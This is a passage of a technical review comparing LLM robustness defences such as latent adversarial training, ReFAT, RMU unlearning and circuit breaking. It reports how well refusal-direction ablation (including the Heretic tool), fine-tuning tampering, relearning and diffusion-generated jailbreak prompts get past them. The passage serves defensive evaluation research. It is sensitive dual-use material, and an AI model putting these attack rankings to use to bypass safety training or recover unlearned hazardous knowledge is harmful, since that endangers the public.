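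Brugere and colleagues provide the broadest test of LAT and ReFAT under different forms of ablation. They ran four attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Original | LAT | ReFAT | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Difference in means with an offset | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Several local directions | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
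| Heretic | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The offset adds back a constant after the removal. The multi-direction attack fits a self-organising map (a grid of points spread over the harmful activations) and derives one direction from each point. Heretic is a free program that tries many combinations of layer, strength and number of directions and keeps the best one.

Heretic is the most informative of the four attacks because it adapts to the model. Neither LAT nor ReFAT gave any protection against it. LAT looks strong if judged only by the attack with an offset, so testing a single form of ablation can be very misleading. LAT's low score under the attack that ablates several directions is weak evidence of robustness, because that attack also did poorly on the original model. The attack may not have suited Qwen. Brugere and colleagues cite earlier work in which it defeated circuit breaking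 after ablating a single direction had failed, but in their own tests on Qwen, ablating a single direction was far more effective than ablating several.

Under two of the attacks, the ReFAT-trained model was much more harmful than the original. This could be a side effect of the training on Qwen or an error in the reimplementation. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, ReFAT reduced the score under the worst ablation attack from 0.83 to 0.64. LAT's score there was 0.004, but only because the attacked model also refused every harmless request.

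ART, which searches for the worst layer during training, did better than LAT and ReFAT against Heretic but still failed often. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which presents a different defence, cites a similar result from ART's original evaluation, where variants of ablation got past ART in 49 to 68% of cases. It also reports that attackers regained a 65% success rate against decoy direction optimisation, which plants a false signal, by re-estimating the refusal direction.

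None of these comparisons tests ReFAT against a gradient search. Yu and colleagues used only the difference in means, Coalson and Hong did not include ReFAT, and Brugere and colleagues say they did not test attackers who optimise a new direction on the defended model. Heretic adjusts how and where it removes directions, but it does not use gradients to find new ones. A PGD search fitted to each request would be a harder test than any in the table.

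## Independent comparisons across many attacks

Che and colleagues ran the same 11 attacks on two collections of models, all derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which avoided many of the differences between papers. Their comparison is only partly independent because three of the 15 authors, including Casper, had also helped develop targeted LAT. Any resulting bias probably favoured LAT.

Five of the attacks change only the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, a modified version of PAIR and a hand-written text. The other six are tampering attacks, which require access to the model's internals. One perturbs the embeddings, one perturbs the activations at an inner layer, and one prunes the 15% of weights that seem to matter least. The remaining three fine-tune the weights for a few steps.

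One collection contains nine chat models. These include the LAT version of Llama 3 that Sheshadri and colleagues released, and their control model, which had refusal training but no perturbations. The other contains the original Llama 3 and 64 versions trained to forget hazardous biology.

### One perturbation for every prompt

LAT fits a separate perturbation to each training request. Che and colleagues instead used universal perturbations in their embedding and latent attacks, so a single perturbation had to work for every prompt. Let $J(x_i,\delta)$ measure how well the perturbation $\delta$ works on prompt $x_i$. Within the same budget, the best universal perturbation can never do better on average than the best separate ones:

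$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\frac1n\sum_i J(x_i,\delta)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}J(x_i,\delta_i).$$

For example, suppose an attacker has only two perturbations for two prompts. Perturbation A works 90% of the time on one prompt and 10% on the other, and perturbation B does the reverse. An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each prompt succeeds 90% of the time, but one who has to use the same perturbation for both succeeds 50% of the time.

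In the biology tests, the perturbation covers the tokens of a fixed introduction, "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology". The latent attack adds it at layer 5. The question itself is not perturbed, but attention carries information from the altered introduction to the later tokens.

A universal perturbation is less able to force particular answers, but it is also a weaker attack than the per-prompt search that LAT uses in training. A model that withstands the universal attack may therefore still fail under a perturbation of the same size fitted to the prompt.

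### Results for the chat models

All the safety-trained chat models were vulnerable to tampering. Fine-tuning was especially effective, even though the attacks used only 16 or 64 examples and 2 to 16 training steps. On eight of the nine models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks got more harmful answers than the best of the five prompt attacks. The exception was a model deliberately trained to comply with every request.

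The success of fine-tuning attacks is a serious problem for anyone who publishes a model's weights, but it is little evidence about whether LAT withstands larger latent perturbations. LAT keeps the weights fixed while it searches for a perturbation and never trains the model to withstand changes to the weights.

Che and colleagues also used Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. It was highly effective, and the tampering attacks generally did no better. This weakens the argument for using tampering as a stress test, because a tester who relied only on tampering results could have underestimated what a skilled attacker can achieve with text. However, the tampering attacks had only one turn and might have been stronger with several.

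### Forgetting hazardous biology

The unlearning experiments measure accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology where random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. A successful method lowers the model's accuracy to nearly 0.25 without harming its other abilities.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) does this by disrupting the activations on hazardous text. Let $M_\theta(t)$ be the activation at a chosen layer for token $t$, and let $u$ be a random direction that stays fixed during training. RMU minimises

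$$\frac1L\sum_{t\in\text{hazardous}}\|M_\theta(t)-c\,u\|^2+\frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{t\in\text{harmless}}\|M_\theta(t)-M_{\theta_0}(t)\|^2,$$

where $L$ is the length of the text and $\theta_0$ are the original weights. The first sum pulls every activation on hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, while the second keeps the activations on harmless text where they were.

RMU with LAT adds a perturbation just before the chosen layer when computing the first sum. It searches for a perturbation that helps the model predict the hazardous text, so training has to disrupt the activations despite this help.

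Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints from the training run of each unlearning method. They then selected the one with the best unlearning score, which rewards a loss of hazardous knowledge and penalises a loss of general ability. The table shows the accuracy of some of the selected models before and after the most effective attack of each kind:

| | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
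|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| ELM (erasure of language memory) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| TAR (tamper attack resistance) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The model trained with LAT was worse at forgetting than the one trained with RMU alone, both before and after the attacks. TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, was the only method to resist tampering well. But it left the model barely able to write fluently. The model scored 0.12 on a scaled version of MT-Bench, where random answers score 0.10.

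Fine-tuning was probably the best tampering attack in most cases. Che and colleagues found that it could recover more than 30 percentage points for every method that preserved the model's general ability, which matches the increases in the table. The figure of 0.64 therefore shows that LAT did not protect the forgotten knowledge against weight changes, but it does not show how well LAT held up under latent perturbations.

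A single step of fine-tuning on 64 passages about harmless biology also raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The passages contained none of the hazardous knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights.

### Why two studies disagree about LAT

In their own experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT made unlearned knowledge harder to relearn. They repeatedly trained each unlearned Zephyr-7B model on the same two hazardous passages for up to 20 steps. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio then reached 0.503 for the model unlearned with RMU alone and 0.430 for the model unlearned with RMU and LAT.

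This difference is too uncertain to support a conclusion. The averages come from three training runs and have standard errors of 0.058 and 0.074. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.058^2+0.074^2}\approx0.094,$$

which is larger than the difference of 0.073. The evidence is somewhat stronger when all the experiments are taken together. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested RMU on cybersecurity, and gradient ascent, a method that directly lowers the probability of the hazardous text, on both subjects. The LAT version had the lower accuracy after relearning in all four comparisons, although never by as much as two standard errors.

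Much of this advantage existed before the relearning began. The increases were about the same with and without LAT, and this is also true of the results from Che and colleagues:

| | Without LAT | With LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues: gradient ascent, biology | 0.374 → 0.630 (+0.256) | 0.269 → 0.554 (+0.285) |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: RMU, cybersecurity | 0.284 → 0.350 (+0.066) | 0.244 → 0.310 (+0.066) |
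| Che and colleagues: RMU, biology | 0.26 → 0.57 (+0.31) | 0.32 → 0.64 (+0.32) |

In these experiments, the version that had forgotten more before the attack also scored lower after it. The two studies' results therefore differ mainly on whether LAT makes a model forget more before the attack.

Sheshadri and colleagues instead report that relearning closed, on average, 74.7% of the gap to the original model without LAT and 59.9% with it, and they conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. But the same increase in accuracy closes a smaller share of a larger gap. In the cybersecurity experiment with RMU, where the original model's accuracy was 0.432, relearning raised accuracy by 0.066 both with and without LAT, which closed 45% of the gap without LAT and 35% with it. Equal increases do not prove that LAT had no effect on relearning, because some of the models were close to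 chance accuracy before relearning, and accuracy doesn't measure how much further a model's knowledge has been suppressed below that point.

Several differences between the studies, including the base model and the RMU settings, could explain why LAT helped forgetting in one and hurt it in the other. Sheshadri and colleagues used Zephyr-7B with $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1200$, while Che and colleagues used Llama-3-8B with $c=20$ and $\alpha=90$. The effect of these values depends on the size of a model's activations, so we can't tell from them which training was stronger.

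With only one run per method, a difference of 0.06 between RMU and RMU with LAT could be due to chance or to when in training each model reached its best unlearning score. The LAT checkpoint kept slightly more ability on two of the three general benchmarks, so longer training might have made it forget more.

The attacks also differed in strength. Sheshadri and colleagues used one attack with two passages. Che and colleagues tried nine kinds of fine-tuning, as well as pruning and the perturbation attacks, and counted the highest score. They say the fine-tuning took at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples, although their settings include runs of 50 steps on 400 examples. The stronger attacks explain why accuracy rose further in their study, but not why the LAT model had forgotten less before any attack.

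LAT has also improved forgetting in tests that use only prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books and then included summaries of the books in its prompts. GPT-4 graded how much knowledge the answers revealed beyond what was in the prompt. LAT reduced the average score from 0.116 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, while MMLU accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.9%. When the researchers stretched the perturbation budget to fit the activations and trained fewer weights, the score fell only from 0.130 to 0.119.

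### Three components of attack success

If a model's weakness to one attack were closely related to its weakness to others, testers would need fewer attacks. To investigate this, Che and colleagues made a table of how much each attack increased each model's biology accuracy, with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each attack. They subtracted each column's average and gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores.

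Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which describes the rows as combinations of a few common patterns. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. A single pattern would have accounted for all of it if the models differed only in overall weakness and every attack exposed this in the same proportions. They conclude that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

The result is less striking because some of the attacks are similar. Correlations among the prompt attacks were between 0.78 and 0.97, so five of the 11 columns contain much the same information. Correlations among the tampering attacks, and between tampering and prompt attacks, were generally weaker.

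The analysis also gives more influence to attacks with large effects, because Che and colleagues did not rescale the columns. Across the eight selected checkpoints, the best prompt attack raised accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 8 to 47. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from tampering attacks, so the three components could account for 89% of it and still describe prompt attacks poorly.

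The count of 64 unlearned models is also misleading, because they come from only eight training runs and checkpoints from the same run are likely to have similar weaknesses. In the chat collection, three components accounted for 96% of the variation, but there can be at most eight components with only nine models.

### Predicting the success of prompt attacks

A latent attack can help to assess a hosted model if the attack's success predicts how well prompt attacks work. In the unlearning experiments, models that were more vulnerable to embedding and latent attacks tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text gave similar correlations. Che and colleagues tested only nine chat models and found no clear relationship between the success of tampering and the success of the five ordinary prompt attacks, although tampering success did correlate with Cascade's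 success.

The paper also tested the unlearned models with a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that was kept secret from the people training the models. The correlations were weaker for this attack, and the paper names only pruning and harmless fine-tuning as still clearly predicting the results. The evidence that latent attacks predict the success of other attacks therefore comes mainly from familiar prompt attacks.

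Che and colleagues then asked whether a tester learns anything from tampering attacks beyond what prompt attacks already show. They fitted regressions that predicted the success of the most effective prompt attack from a few other attacks, and tested the regressions on models from an unlearning method left out of the fitting. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when tampering attacks were included, which raises the variation explained from about 59% to 69%.

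The five best sets of three predictors each contained at least one tampering attack. Two included the embedding attack, and none included the latent attack. Perturbing activations may still reveal something the other attacks miss, but these results give little reason to prefer the latent attack as a predictor. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of average, as opposed to worst-case, success across prompt attacks.

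Che and colleagues argue that the regressions probably underestimate the value of tampering. The results of the two most effective prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, had a correlation of 0.88, so a tester can already predict one fairly well from the other. A future attack may be less similar to existing ones, in which case tampering would reveal more.

Tampering can also give a cautious upper estimate of how much prompt attacks could achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models, and at least as well as the secret attack on 60 of 65. Che and colleagues do not report a similar result for latent attacks.

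The estimate can be very loose. Fine-tuning and the other tampering attacks raised accuracy to 0.66 on the model with circuit breaking, while no prompt attack raised it above 0.28. A developer who required every hosted model to withstand fine-tuning might therefore reject some models that are hard to attack with prompts.

In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) nevertheless argues that resistance to a small amount of fine-tuning could support a safety case for a closed model, since fine-tuning brings out harmful abilities at least as well as any other known method. The Cascade results count against treating this as a general rule. Casper also said in the talk that LAT had helped but had not solved the problem as hoped.

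### Prompts from a diffusion model

The prompt attacks in these comparisons were fairly weak. Several used a single text meant to work on many questions, which limits them in the same way as the universal perturbations. LAT looks less robust against attacks fitted to individual requests.

Hu and colleagues tested a LAT version of Llama-3-8B with an attack called Inpainting, in which a diffusion language model writes prompts for a given harmful answer. LAT kept the success rates of GCG and PAIR low, but Inpainting succeeded on 94% of requests against LAT and 77% against MixAT.

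*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks that use diffusion models, reports similar success rates for this approach: 91% of requests against a LAT version of Llama-3-8B, 93% against circuit breaking and 100% against the ordinary model. The attacker does not need to access the target's weights or optimise the prompts for the target.

These rates allow for up to 2,000 attempts at each request, so they don't mean that most of the prompts worked. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, a rate of 91% would require

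$$1-(1-p)^{2000}=0.91,\qquad p\approx0.0012,$$

or about one successful prompt in 830. LAT could have made individual prompts much less likely to work and still have failed on almost every request by the end. A hosted service could limit the number of attempts or notice that someone keeps making similar requests. Someone running the model on their own computer would face no such restriction.

Hu and colleagues' own defence, DAT, had a worst-case ASR of 36% on Llama 3, compared with 77% for MixAT, the next best method. DAT trains on prompts from a diffusion model, so some of its advantage against Inpainting may come from having trained on similar prompts. LAT trains only on perturbations around a fixed set of requests, which seems to leave the model unprotected against many other ways of asking for the same harmful answer.
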